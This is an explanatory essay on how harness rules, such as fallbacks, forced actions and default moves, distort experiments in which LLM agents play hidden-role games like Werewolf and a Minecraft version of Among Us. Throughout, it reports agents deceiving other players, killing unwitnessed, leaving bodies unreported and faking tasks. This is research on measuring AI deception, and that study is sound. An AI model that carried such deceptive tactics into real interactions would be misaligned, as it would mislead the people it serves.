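# Rule-based overrides in LLM agent experiments and what they do to the results

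## From a model's reply to an executed action

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and returns text. To study how such a model bargains, cooperates or lies, researchers connect it to an environment, usually a game or a simulation, through a program that carries out what the model writes. The model and the program together make up an LLM agent. The program can also change what the agent does. It may substitute a default action for an unreadable reply, replace a legal action with a different one, or add a missing line to the description the model receives next.

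A fixed rule of this kind is a guardrail, and an override occurs each time it changes something. Researchers have sensible reasons for writing guardrails (one garbled reply can otherwise stop a whole game), but the results then include the overrides too. If a paper reports that its agents called a meeting after every murder, a reader needs to know whether those meetings came from the model's replies or from the code.

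### The agent loop

Every such experiment runs on a loop. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a simple version in which the agent gets a prompt, calls the model, carries out an action, observes what happened and starts again. In more detail, a turn begins when the environment produces an observation, such as a list of who is in the room. Code builds a prompt from the observation, the rules, some memory of earlier turns and often a menu of legal actions. The model replies. A parser tries to extract an action from the reply, and a legality check compares the result with the rules of the current phase. A guardrail may then change the action. The environment carries out whatever it receives, and its new state supplies the next observation.

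The sample prompt in *AMONGAGENTS* (2024), a text version of the video game Among Us, lists the player's location, the other players there, the events so far, the player's tasks and a numbered menu of actions, such as moving to another room or calling a meeting with the emergency button. The model must write a summary, a plan and one action, in that order, each under its own heading. A parser for such replies must find the text under the last heading and match it to the menu, and either step can fail.

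The harness is all the code around the model: prompts, memory, parser, guardrails and the link to the environment. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the equation Agent = Model + Harness and counts deterministic hooks around the model as part of the harness. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) includes a layer that checks, constrains and repairs execution, and notes that the harness also determines which observations reach the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. This matters much more when the harness contains rules about how to play than when it only passes messages back and forth.

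### Hidden-role games

Many of the experiments that raise this problem use social deduction (or hidden-role) games, in which a small minority of players know who is in their group and hide among a majority who don't. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes these games as the standard test bed for deception by LLM agents, because the secret role gives a player an explicit incentive to deceive and the closed rules let the experimenter observe and score each deceptive act.

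In Werewolf (also called Mafia), the werewolves secretly kill a player each night, and by day the survivors argue and vote to remove a suspect. The villagers win if they remove every werewolf, and the werewolves win once there are as many of them as there are other players left.

In Among Us, players also move around a map. Crewmates complete small tasks, while impostors pretend to do tasks and kill crewmates when nobody is watching. A player can summon everyone to a meeting by reporting a body or pressing the emergency button. The players then talk, vote, and eject whoever gets the most votes. Crewmates win by finishing all their tasks or ejecting all the impostors, and impostors win when the living crewmates no longer outnumber them. In the version that Ahn and colleagues built, two impostors face six crewmates, a tied vote ejects nobody, and the impostors also win if the match reaches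 its limit of 200 steps. Players in this version cannot chat outside meetings, so a guardrail that calls meetings affects the crewmates' only chance to pool what they have seen and vote someone out.

### One turn of Werewolf

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, ran nine-player games of Werewolf with three werewolves, three plain villagers and three villagers with special powers. The seer privately checks one player each night, the witch can save the night's victim or poison someone, and the hunter may shoot a player under certain conditions when dying. The researchers wanted to know whether a running estimate of everyone's role, kept by code outside the model, changes how the agents play. They needed a record of every decision to answer this, and their paper describes each step from the model's reply to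 the executed action.

Only the game engine holds the true roles. Before each decision, a context builder assembles the information one player is allowed to know. Gao and colleagues define this information as a function of the public history, that player's private history, the visible status of the players (who is alive) and the types of action legal at that moment. The builder converts the result to plain data before passing it to the model. Gao and colleagues stress that the code enforces this boundary, rather than an instruction in the prompt. For example, a villager's model doesn't need to be told to ignore the role list because it never receives the list.

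Suppose the model playing the witch replies with a paragraph that ends in a request to poison Player 5. The parser converts the paragraph into one of eight structured actions: speak, vote, nominate a night kill, check, save, poison, shoot, or skip. The canonicalizer then removes or rejects non-standard action types, text that leaks a role, remarks about being an AI, and passages that look like the model's private reasoning. Next, a validator checks whether the role and phase allow the action. For instance, a seer cannot poison, and nobody can vote for an ineligible player in a tie-break. If parsing or validation fails, a fallback policy picks a safe legal action where it can, and the system records the failure. The engine applies the action only after these steps, then issues the events that go into later prompts.

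The fallback is clearly a guardrail. The canonicalizer is also one, though less obviously, because a speech is an action and code that removes a sentence from it changes what the other eight players read. Gao and colleagues report that the canonicalizer caught one attempt to put private reasoning into the game.

Across the 200 games in which the agents saw the role estimates, the fallback fired on 28 of 11,724 decisions, a low override rate of 0.24%. Up to 14% of the games could have been affected, if each of the 28 fell in a separate game, but the paper gives no per-game count. Some substitutions also matter more than others. The researchers point out that a failed witch action may turn into a skip, so the village loses a save or a poisoning, whereas other werewolves can make up for one werewolf's failed nomination. They do not list the fallback action for each role and phase, but they plan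 to release the decision traces, which record whether the fallback fired on each decision.

Other harnesses handle bad replies differently. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of interactive games, documents an example agent that trims blank space from the reply and forwards the rest, so an unrecognised word raises an error and ends the game. Its documentation suggests searching the reply for something that looks like an action, falling back to a random valid action or the previous one, and logging the bad reply. In one game of *MINDGAMES* (2026), a live arena for LLM agents, the engine replaces an invalid action with "cooperate", which keeps the game going but introduces a strategic move that the model did not make.

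### A crewmate beside a body

In an invented example, five players, Red, Blue, Green, Yellow and White, play Among Us, with White as the only impostor. White has killed Blue in the electrical room. Green, a crewmate with a task there, walks in and stands beside the body. The prompt lists three actions: finish the task, leave the room, or report the body, which calls a meeting. Green's model replies, "I will finish my task."

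This parses without error, and it passes the legality check because crewmates may finish tasks at any time. *RuleSmith* (2026), a study of LLM agents that help to balance the rules of a strategy game, notes that enforcing legality cannot detect a move that is legal but poor. But the harness in the example also has a rule that calls a meeting when a crewmate stands beside an unreported body. The environment therefore receives a meeting call, and the four survivors gather to talk and vote.

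The model's proposed action was to finish the task, but the executed action was the meeting call. The meeting call is a forced action because the model's proposal was readable and legal. If the reply had been unreadable and the code had substituted the same meeting call, it would have been a default action. A log that holds only executed actions shows the same line in both cases.

The rule reflects the researcher's judgement about strategy, not the model's. Reporting a body is usually the sensible move for a crewmate, but crewmates also win by completing their tasks, and if Green's task was the last one outstanding, the model's reply would have won the game immediately. The override also affects later turns. Green's memory may now include the line "You reported the body", and the model will then argue its case in the meeting from a history that contains an act it never proposed.

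### What the experiment measures

Let *s* be the game state and *a* the action the model proposes, with *a* = none when the parser finds no usable action. The guardrail code is a function *g*, and the environment executes *g*(*a*, *s*). If *g*(*a*, *s*) = *a*, the guardrail has changed nothing. In the example, *s* is "crewmate beside an unreported body", *a* is "finish task" and *g*(*a*, *s*) is "call meeting".

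A second function, *h*, processes each observation *o* from the environment, and the model receives *h*(*o*). In many experiments *h* leaves *o* unchanged. If the description of the electrical room had left out the body and code had added it, Green's model would have replied to the corrected observation.

Standard software supports both functions. Gymnasium, a library of environments for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), provides wrappers that transform actions on their way into an environment and observations on their way out. According to Gymnasium's *Action Wrappers* page, the environment must accept the transformed action, but the input may come from a different set. This suits *g*, which must always return a playable move but may receive "none" as input. The library's own examples make mild changes, such as clipping an action, but a wrapper could also apply a rule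 that calls meetings.

Now write π(*a* | *h*(*o*)) for the probability that the model proposes *a* after receiving *h*(*o*). The probability that the environment executes some action *b* is then

P(*b* executed in *s*) = the sum of π(*a* | *h*(*o*)) over every *a* for which *g*(*a*, *s*) = *b*.

A model beside a body might report it 30% of the time, finish its task 60% of the time and write something unreadable the remaining 10%. If the guardrail turns all three into a meeting call, the executed reporting rate is 100%, the same as for a model that reports 90% of the time. Running more games won't distinguish the two models by their executed reports, because the outcome in that state no longer depends on π. The experiment measures the combined effect of the model, *g* and *h*, which can be separated only with a record of the model's proposals.

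The harness in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), an evaluation of models that control robots, keeps such a record, with separate entries for the actions the model proposed, the commands the system issued and the outcomes that followed. Recording outcomes is useful outside robotics too. In *RuleSmith*'s strategy game, an action can be valid when an agent proposes it but fail because an earlier move in the same turn has taken the square. The engine converts such actions to a pass. This happened to 1,126 of 33,834 attempted actions (3.33%) in 500 games with 8-billion-parameter models, and to 4.63% in 200 games with smaller models.

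### Filters, constrained decoding and prompts

In most writing on AI safety, "guardrail" means a filter against harm. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a typical example, intercepts user messages, tool calls, tool results and replies, and checks them for instructions that an attacker has planted and for risky actions that the user did not intend. Its checks are prompts to a language model, whereas the override rules in game experiments are fixed code. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) returns a flagged tool call to the agent with an explanation, and the model revises its next step, so the revised action is still the model's own. The meeting rule, by contrast, overrides a harmless action, finishing a task, and gives Green's model no chance to revise it.

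A closer relative, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), predates LLM agents. It places a "shield" between a learning agent and its environment. A post-posed shield checks the actions the agent selects and overwrites the unsafe ones. This has the same form as *g*, with "unsafe" as the condition where *g* allows any condition the researcher writes. A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses, offering it only safe actions.

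Constrained decoding resembles the preemptive kind. It limits the text as the model generates it, for example so that the reply can only be an item on the menu. The parser then always finds an action and has nothing to repair. Constrained decoding still affects the result, since the model might otherwise have written something off the menu, but it acts before the model has made a proposal, whereas an override changes a proposal already made.

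An instruction in the prompt also takes effect before the reply, but the model can disregard it. Ahn and colleagues prompt the model playing a crewmate near a corpse to decide whether to report immediately, adding that the answer is usually yes for crewmates. The model answers true or false, and if it answers false, the agent delays the report. Such a hint may make reporting much more likely, but the game still carries out the choice in the reply. If that hint had replaced the meeting rule, Green would have finished the task and left Blue's body unreported.

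## Why researchers override the model: an Among Us study in Minecraft

Researchers put guardrails in a harness for four main reasons. One unreadable reply can halt a game. A model may see or navigate too poorly for the behaviour under study to occur. One agent's mistake can spoil the game for the other players. Failed games also cost money. Each reason supports only some overrides, and the Minecraft version of Among Us that Ahn and colleagues built illustrates this. Their harness contains several kinds of guardrail, and they measured the effect of one.

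### Unreadable replies

Early hidden-role experiments used default actions because models sometimes failed to give a clear answer. In *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation* (2023), LLM agents played Avalon, a game in which everyone votes on the team for each quest, and the team members then vote for the quest to succeed or fail. The code counted an unclear vote on the team as approval and an unclear vote on the quest as a vote to fail. When an agent named too few players for a quest, the code asked again several times and then chose at random. The researchers used these rules so that the game would "proceed smoothly".

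*Helmsman of the Masses?* (2024), a study of opinion leadership in Werewolf, replaces invalid replies with a different default in each phase. An invalid reply at night becomes a random choice from the available options, an invalid speech becomes silence, and an invalid vote becomes an abstention.

The need to keep a game going justifies inserting a move when a model gives no usable reply, but it doesn't determine which move. In Werewolf, an abstention and a random vote both keep the game going. In Avalon, a default vote to fail the quest does too, but it is an act of sabotage, and the rule applies it even to loyal players. Keeping the game going is also no reason to replace a reply that the program could read and the rules allowed.

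Often the program can repeat the request. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a test of inductive reasoning through rule-discovery games, the engine resends a failed request to the player up to three more times within the same turn. These retries were enough for every model to complete every game. The poker simulator in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes up to 60 attempts and then stops with an error. It still overrides readable requests for illegal actions, replacing them with a call, or with a fold when calling is illegal.

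Another option is to abort the game after three consecutive failed attempts, as the harness does in *Words to World* (2026), a benchmark in physical environments. It never inserts a random legal move, which keeps invented moves out of the data, but the completed games may overrepresent the models that had the least trouble.

### Weak perception

A model can also write readable replies and still fail because it misreads the scene. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes a puzzle game in which the model GPT-5.6 Terra could improve its own harness between attempts. When it could change only its memory, it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write code to inspect the pixels, it cleared that level in 32 actions and finished the whole game in 256. The researchers concluded that perception, not strategy, had limited the model.

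Results like this justify giving a model information it cannot extract for itself, as long as the study isn't testing whether it can. For example, the harness in *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) reads the layout of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, directly from the game and gives the model a list of coordinates. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) found that such help improved play in Sokoban, but that text descriptions of the screen made less difference in Super Mario Bros.

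The model still picks the moves in both harnesses. Weak perception doesn't justify having code pick them, and a result obtained with the harness's help doesn't show what the model can do without it.

### Other players and the budget

In a game with several agents, one agent's error can ruin everyone's data. In Colonel Blotto, one of the games in *MINDGAMES*, a player who makes two consecutive invalid actions loses the match, so the opponent gets a win that reveals little about its skill. Substituting a default action avoids the forfeit, but the other players may react to the default. In *Helmsman of the Masses?*, they read that the player "said nothing", which could count against that player in a game about suspicion. Researchers who want to protect the other players' data therefore have a reason to use the least informative substitute available, such as a notice of a technical fault.

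Cost is a reason to rescue a game instead of discarding it. Ahn and colleagues limited their matches to eight players partly because the cost of running the models rises roughly in proportion to the number of agents. But cost doesn't justify leaving a rescue unrecorded, since a log entry costs almost nothing.

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the 1,855 games and their ablations cost about $80 in model calls. But the researchers had to check each recorded move against the raw reply, because the outcome records did not distinguish the parser's defaults from the models' choices. They then withdrew the claims that rested mostly on parser output, including their entire strategic profile of one model, Kimi K2.

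### MineAmongUs and ARIA

Ahn and colleagues built MineAmongUs, a version of Among Us set in a 3D Minecraft map, to study deception through action as well as speech. Text games can't easily show deception through action. The players are vision-language models (VLMs), which accept images as well as text. At each step, an agent receives a first-person image, its position, the state of the game and the chat so far. It acts through a short JavaScript program that makes its character walk, attack or press a button.

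ARIA is the harness that connects the models to this environment. On each step outside meetings, a planner (itself a model call) picks a mode: kill, report a body, work on a mission (the game's word for a crewmate's task), or explore. Crewmates cannot pick kill. A module for the chosen mode then makes further model calls to settle the details, and code or another model call produces the JavaScript.

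Researchers can vary five parts of ARIA: information about other players' positions, memory, planning, reflection after meetings, and prompt style. Ahn and colleagues designed it this way so they could trace a behaviour to a particular component. Most of the harness's fixed rules are not among these five parts.

| Rule | Trigger | Roles | What the code does | Firing count | On/off comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
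| Planner fallback | The planning call fails or returns an invalid mode | Both | Impostors kill if ready and in range, otherwise stalk or explore; crewmates report a visible body, do missions or explore | None | None |
| Module fallbacks | A reply is unreadable or invalid, or the call times out | Both | Votes for the most suspected player, sends a pre-written chat message, applies a rule for kill or report, or wanders or does nothing | None | None |
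| Witness check | An impostor attempts a kill | Impostors | Looks behind and ahead, then kills, stalks or retreats | Scans per game in one comparison, but not cancelled kills | None |
| Surveillance | An agent finishes a move or mission action | Crewmates | Looks both ways, stores what the model sees and raises a suspect's score by 0.1 | None | None |
| Emergency check | Surveillance finds something notable | Crewmates | Asks the model whether to call a meeting | None | None |
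| Position tracking | Every step | Both | Lists the last known positions of the living players | Always on | Yes |
| Program timeout | An action runs for 30 seconds | Both | Stops the action | None | None |

Ahn and colleagues describe no retries before a fallback. If a model's reply fails to parse, the rule takes over.

The planner fallback can lead to a kill that no model proposed. If an impostor's planning reply is unreadable while a crewmate is within range and the impostor is ready to attack, the code picks the kill mode. The model then only answers questions about which players it can see, and if it reports the target ahead and no witness behind, the code attacks.

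Ahn and colleagues give two arguments for the fallbacks. The first, that they prevent a single failed call from stalling a match, is clearly true. The second is that differences between configurations can still be attributed to the components the researchers varied, rather than to how reliably the calls succeed. This follows only if failures are very rare or affect every configuration about equally.

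Fallbacks may not be equally common across models and configurations. One memory setting adds a model call on every step, and one planning setting adds a call every five steps, so some configurations have more chances to fail. Most models' replies were limited to 256 tokens, but the limit was at least 8,192 for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which use tokens for reasoning. A reply that hits the limit before its answer is complete may be unreadable. Fallback counts for each model and configuration would show whether these differences matter.

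### Automatic surveillance and emergency calls

After a crewmate moves or works on a mission, ARIA's surveillance module turns the character to look backward and then forward. The model describes the view in each direction and names any suspect. If it reports a suspect, a fresh body or a killing in progress, the emergency module starts automatically and bypasses the planner, but ARIA doesn't force the crewmate to call a meeting.

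The emergency prompt then asks the model whether to call a meeting, and tells it not to call one without evidence or soon after another meeting. If the model answers yes, code walks the character to the emergency button and presses it; otherwise the game continues. This rule makes the model consider a meeting it had not raised, but leaves the decision to the model. The rule in the invented example of Green and the body overrode the model's decision by turning "finish my task" into a meeting call.

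The automatic trigger still shapes play, because a crewmate's planner cannot choose the emergency button. An ARIA crewmate can consider calling a meeting only when the harness prompts it to, after surveillance has flagged something. In *AMONGAGENTS*, the menu can offer players the button directly.

Neither the surveillance module nor the emergency module runs for impostors. Ahn and colleagues explain that impostors don't need surveillance because the witness check already makes them look behind. But that check runs only when an impostor is trying to kill, while crewmates also look around after ordinary actions. The study also counts 25 cases of "weaponized meeting" in 192 matches, in which an impostor initiates an emergency meeting to cause confusion. Since impostors can't use the emergency module, it is unclear how they did this, unless some of these cases were body reports.

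The paper's appendices are also inconsistent about the button. One describes the automatic check that can end in a press, but according to another, ARIA does not press the button on its own. The results suggest that it sometimes does. In five matches with Qwen3.6-27B, the impostors killed nobody, yet the matches averaged one meeting each. With no bodies to report, those meetings presumably came from the button.

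More meetings could help crewmates even when the vote removes nobody, because impostors must wait three minutes after every meeting before they can kill, and crewmates can use that time to work on their missions. Crewmates won 105 of the 192 matches in the main harness comparison, 98 by finishing missions and only seven by voting out the impostors. Ahn and colleagues ran no matches with the two modules switched off, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

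### The witness check

ARIA's clearest forced action applies to impostors. When the planner chooses to kill, the code makes the character look behind and asks the model whether it sees a witness. If the model reports one, the code cancels the kill and sends the impostor elsewhere on the next step. The planner's choice was readable and legal, but the code replaced it to enforce a rule about sensible play.

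In one match, a false observation triggered the rule. The model Qwen3.5-9B reported two witnesses behind it, named Herobrine and Alex. Neither was in the game, but ARIA still cancelled the kill.

This rule affects what the study can conclude about deception. Ahn and colleagues sorted the impostors' deceptive acts into 23 categories and had a model, Qwen3.6-27B, label them in the game logs. They then calculated how strongly the number of acts in each category correlated with an impostor win, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. "Witness-aware kill" had the highest correlation, 0.434. This category covers kills made only after the impostor checks for observers and finds the risk low. But ARIA's code requires that check before every kill, so the caution comes from the rule, even though the model makes the visual judgement. A kill also brings the impostors closer to winning whether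 or not anyone checked for witnesses, so some correlation is to be expected.

"Post-kill flee" came second, at 0.414. Fleeing is a scripted routine in ARIA. Ahn and colleagues list whether to flee among the agents' strategic decisions, but in their description, the kill module does not query the model about fleeing.

The code also affects the labels through the private log, where ARIA writes a line of intent for scripted actions, such as "I am stalking [target's name] to set up a kill". Ahn and colleagues state that these lines appear whichever model is playing. The labelling model uses these lines as evidence, so it may find a deceptive purpose that a programmer wrote in advance.

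A small side experiment is hard to interpret for the same reason. When Ahn and colleagues raised GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort, its win rate as impostor fell from 58% to 21% over 24 matches. In its plans, the model repeatedly put off kills until no witnesses were around. More reasoning may have made the model more cautious. It may also have made the model report more witnesses, in which case the code would have cancelled more kills. A count of cancelled kills would help separate the two explanations.

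### "Strategic non-reporting"

ARIA's report module has both impostors and crewmates decide whether to report a nearby body. When an agent declines, Ahn and colleagues name the refusal according to the agent's role rather than its reason, calling it "strategic non-reporting" for an impostor and "tactical delay" for a crewmate.

The name often fits impostors. Their prompt describes walking away as a strategic option, and some logs contain a clear motive. In one match, an impostor called Olivia left a body unreported, writing in her plan that others were nearby and that she had better stay with two named players.

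But an impostor might also fail to report because the model call failed and ARIA fell back on a rule. Ahn and colleagues don't specify that rule or say whether the log given to the labelling model records the fallback. They count 187 cases of strategic non-reporting, and the category has the third-highest correlation with impostor wins, at 0.270.

Independent annotation partly supports the category. A doctoral student who had not seen the categories read five game logs and identified the same behaviour, but named it "Body Non-Report", which describes the act without assuming a motive. Annotators can agree that an impostor left a body behind without knowing why it did so, and they would all be misled in the same way by a log that omits fallbacks.

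### Play without position tracking

Position tracking is the only override in ARIA that Ahn and colleagues tested directly. In the first-person setting, the prompt lists only players who are within 36 blocks, inside the field of view and not behind a wall, and the code keeps no record of them for the next step. In the "privileged" setting, the code stores where it last detected each player, and it detects anyone within about 96 blocks, even through walls or behind the agent. Both settings include the first-person image.

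Ahn and colleagues ran five matches in each setting with each of two models, changing only the information the impostors received. With privileged information, GPT-4.1-mini impostors made 3.0 kills per match and won two of five matches. With first-person information, they made no kills and won none. Qwen3.6-27B impostors made 3.4 kills per match and won two matches with privileged information. With first-person information, they made no kills and won one match, only because it ran out of steps.

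These agents made no kills in ten matches without the help, compared with about three per match with it, which is strong evidence that they needed it. The win rates are much weaker evidence, because both of GPT-4.1-mini's wins would fall in the privileged matches 22% of the time even if the setting made no difference to its chances.

In the Qwen3.6-27B matches, the planner chose to kill on 19.8% of steps with privileged information but on only 0.8% without it, usually because no target was in view. When an impostor did start to approach a target, the target often moved out of sight, and the agent had no record of where it had been. Witness-check scans fell from 40 per match with privileged information to 2.4 without it. Even in the privileged matches, those 40 scans led to only 3.4 kills. The figures don't separate the scans that found a witness from those that found no target.

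Two further tests with GPT-4.1-mini, again with five matches each, used intermediate settings. When the code stored positions but detected players only within 36 blocks, impostors made 2.0 kills per match and won no matches. When the code tracked players at full range but the agents received no images, kills fell to 0.2 per match and impostors again won no matches.

Ahn and colleagues conclude that coordinates cannot replace vision. This is true of ARIA, but the witness check may be part of the reason. The code requires this visual check before each attack, and the check becomes unreliable without an image. Only a run with both the images and the check removed could show whether the agents needed vision for anything other than passing the check.

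### The 192-match comparison

After these tests, Ahn and colleagues gave both roles privileged information in every match and varied the other four components. The impostors played in all 16 combinations of two memory settings, two planning settings, reflection on or off, and two prompt styles. The impostors faced two types of crewmate, and the same model played both sides. With two models and three repetitions of each combination, there were 192 matches, or 48 for each pairing of model and crewmate type.

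Qwen3.6-27B impostors won 44% of matches against crewmates that kept a running estimate of everyone's guilt and planned one step at a time. They won 52% against crewmates that kept a plain record of recent steps and planned further ahead. For GPT-4.1-mini, the same change in the crewmates cut the impostors' win rate from 60% to 25%.

A 35-point drop with no change of model shows how much a harness can matter. The crewmates' memory and planning changed together, so the result doesn't show which component was responsible. With the other model, the effect was in the opposite direction.

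The impostors' own components had smaller effects. Longer-term planning and reflection each raised the impostor win rate by 9.4 points across the 192 matches (one-sided p = 0.096). Memory and prompt style each changed it by 7.3 points, with weaker evidence. Planning and reflection pass the 10% threshold that Ahn and colleagues had set in advance, but none of the four effects is significant at the usual 5% level, and they describe the results as trends. Memory, planning and reflection had effects in the same directions with two more models, but for planning and reflection the difference was 2 points, about one match in 48.

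The fixed rules were active in all 192 matches. This makes the comparison between configurations fairer than if some had lacked the rules, but it also means the comparison cannot show what the rules contributed.

### The spatial scaffold

Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that privileged information limits their claims. They ask readers to treat the measurements as describing "embodied deception under this spatial scaffold", and they leave fully first-person play to future work. Their own tests support this limit. The agents deceived one another in a 3D world while code tracked everyone's location, and without that help the impostors never killed anyone.

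The limit is too narrow, though, because it covers only position tracking. The paper's main conclusion is that non-verbal deception contributes more to impostor wins than verbal deception. The two strongest within-match correlations supporting this conclusion are for witness-aware kills and for fleeing afterwards, but the harness scripts much of both behaviors.

Comparisons with other studies are also hard to interpret. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) found that agents in 1,100 text games of Among Us deceived mainly by equivocation. In MineAmongUs, equivocation made up about 0.6% of the labelled acts. Ahn and colleagues suggest that impostors who can act have less need for vague talk. That may be right, but the two studies also use different harnesses and classify deception differently.

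Fake missions seem to be better evidence about the models themselves, because no rule makes an impostor pretend to work. Ahn and colleagues compared the three most successful impostor models with the three least successful among the 12 they tested. The most successful models faked missions 12.64 times per match, compared with 1.91 times for the least successful. The least successful models wandered aimlessly more often, 9.66 times per match compared with 6.90.

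But the fallbacks could produce the same pattern. When an impostor's planning call fails, the code makes the impostor kill, stalk or explore, and never sends it to a mission. When a mission call fails, the agent wanders or does nothing. A model with many unreadable replies would therefore fake fewer missions and wander more, regardless of how well it can deceive. The prompts also encourage impostors to fake missions, so some of the gap may reflect how well each model follows the prompt. Without fallback counts for the six models, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the models' choices.

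## Replaced actions and corrected observations

ARIA's planner fallback replaces a reply the program could not use, while its witness check can cancel a readable, legal choice. How much a reader can still learn about the model depends on what the program had received before it changed the action. Observation overrides happen before the model replies and change the information it uses to choose.

### Format repair

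The mildest change to an action is format repair, in which the code extracts an action given in the wrong form and drops the rest of the reply. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) documents its repair rules in unusual detail. The study tested whether messages make players stick to one action. Pairs of small open-weight models played four games for ten rounds, with or without a short message before each move. In every game, both players chose A or B at the same time. Players changed their action between one round and the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

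The parser first deletes anything the model has marked as private thinking, including a passage whose end is never marked. If only the letter A or B remains, the parser accepts it. Otherwise, it takes the first A or B that stands alone as a word.

This rule handles "I choose B" correctly, but it can misread longer replies. It records "A rational player would choose B" as A because the sentence begins with the article "A". The system prompt may encourage such sentences, since it requires a single letter but ends with an instruction to reason "step by step". The study's error count doesn't include these misreadings because the parser records an error only when it finds no letter.

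ARC Prize's suggestion to search a reply for the first word that looks like an action has the same weakness. "ACTION1 would hit the wall, so ACTION2" is read as ACTION1. Taking the last match instead would read this reply correctly but misread others, such as "B, because I don't trust A".

### Retries

When the code finds no legal action in a reply, it can prompt the model again, often with an error message. *MINDGAMES* allows one retry in Secret Mafia (its version of Mafia) and in Colonel Blotto. Lorè and colleagues repeat a request only if the software running the model fails, not after an unreadable reply.

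A retry leaves the decision with the model, but an error message changes the model's prompt. Secret Mafia has a doctor who can protect a player each night, and *MINDGAMES* reports 45 attempts to protect someone already out of the game. A message such as "You cannot protect Player 3, who is dead" would correct the agent's beliefs about the game as well as its move. In a study of whether agents remember who is alive, that message would give away the answer.

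Repeating the same prompt without an explanation avoids this problem, but it still biases the results toward whichever choice the model more often writes in the required form. For example, if a model tends to add a long justification when it defects, more of its defections will be rejected, and it will cooperate in some of the repeated requests.

### Default actions

When a model gives no usable reply and no retries are left, the code must insert an action or stop. Suppose a model playing the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates in 50% of rounds, defects in 20% and writes something unreadable in the other 30%. The executed cooperation rate is 50% if the code defaults to defecting, 80% if it defaults to cooperating, and 65% on average if it tosses a coin. Dropping the unreadable rounds gives 71%, as does retrying until the model answers, if it still cooperates and defects in the same proportions.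 We can't tell from any of these figures what the model would have chosen in the unreadable rounds.

Lorè and colleagues use B as the default for unreadable replies in all four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B is defection, and it earns the player 5 points instead of 3 against a partner who plays A, and 1 instead of 0 against a partner who plays B. In Harmony, a game in which the players' interests align, B earns the player 4 fewer points than A would against a partner who plays A, and 3 fewer against a partner who plays B. A model with many unreadable replies would therefore seem selfish in the Prisoner's Dilemma and seem to act against its own interests in Harmony.

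The default could also affect Lorè and colleagues' main measure, how often players switch. If a player otherwise chose A in all ten rounds, a single B in the middle of the game would create two switches out of a possible nine. They limit this effect by scoring the round and then ending the pairing, and they exclude every pairing with an error from the main analysis.

Only 39 of the 19,200 pairings were of this kind, and 38 of them involved two of the four models, Falcon and Granite. The default was too rare to distort this study. When the researchers put the defaults and shortened games back in, neither switching rate changed by more than 0.02 percentage points, and none of the 96 comparisons gained or lost significance.

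*MINDGAMES* uses the opposite default in its three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, replacing unreadable moves with cooperation. The organisers recorded no errors in the 1,012 games of the final stage, which they attribute partly to the automatic replacement. One team reported that its trained agents had settled into constant defection in this game. If such an agent tried to defect but its move was unreadable, its opponents would see it cooperate.

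Milkowski and Weninger use a default that looks more passive. If a model produces no text when asked to speak, the code logs an abstention. They ran 100 text games of Among Us in each of 11 configurations, with four to eight players, all run by Llama 3.2. Each meeting has three rounds of discussion followed by a vote.

As in Werewolf, the silence may draw suspicion, and the other players lose whatever the speaker might have reported. The default also matters for studying deception, because the log records the same abstention whether an impostor's reply failed or the impostor chose to say nothing. Milkowski and Weninger draw on interpersonal deception theory, which treats concealment as one way to deceive.

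The results suggest that lost speech has little effect on who wins. In a regression across the games, crews that ejected more players won more often, while the number of discussions and the amount of talk had almost no relation to winning. A lost vote could matter much more. Suppose three crewmates and one impostor are alive. Two crewmates vote against the impostor, the third abstains, and the impostor votes against a crewmate, so the impostor is ejected. If code changed one of the two votes against the impostor to an abstention, the vote would be tied one to one and the impostor would stay in the game.

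The table compares these defaults with others, including those in the Avalon study described earlier.

| Setting | Trigger | What the code does | How this can push the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorè and colleagues, four two-player games | No standalone A or B | Plays B, scores the round and ends the pairing | Towards defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma and lower scores in Harmony; shorter games |
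| *MINDGAMES*, Prisoner's Dilemma | Invalid decision | Cooperates | Towards cooperation and an error count of zero |
| Milkowski and Weninger, Among Us meetings | Missing text | Logs an abstention | Towards silence, with less evidence for the crew and possible suspicion of the silent player |
| Avalon study, vote on the team | Unclear vote | Approves the team | Towards agreement |
| Avalon study, vote on the quest | Unclear vote | Votes to fail the quest | Towards sabotage, even by loyal players |
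| ARC Prize, example agent | Unrecognised action | Raises an error, which ends the game | Towards low scores for models that format replies badly |
| ARC Prize, suggested fallback | Unrecognised action | Picks a random valid action | Towards chance-level play |
| ARC Prize, suggested fallback | Unrecognised action | Repeats the previous action | Towards apparent persistence, whether the last action was good or bad |

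The effect of a random replacement action depends on the list the code draws from. The valid action names in ARC Prize's documentation include RESET and six numbered actions, so a draw from the whole list could erase the agent's progress. In a negotiation, a harness that records unreadable replies as opposition would make deadlock more likely.

A default is easier to defend when it works against the paper's claim. In the study by Lorè and colleagues, including the defaults reduced the estimated benefit of messages from 44.88 to 44.85 percentage points. If the researchers had instead repeated the player's previous action, every default would have counted as a round without a switch, which is the behaviour they were measuring.

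### Blocked and forced actions

The program blocks an action when it can read the player's reply but refuses the proposed move, either because the move is illegal or because a rule treats it as unwise. The player then loses the move or receives a substitute. ARIA's cancelled kills are an example.

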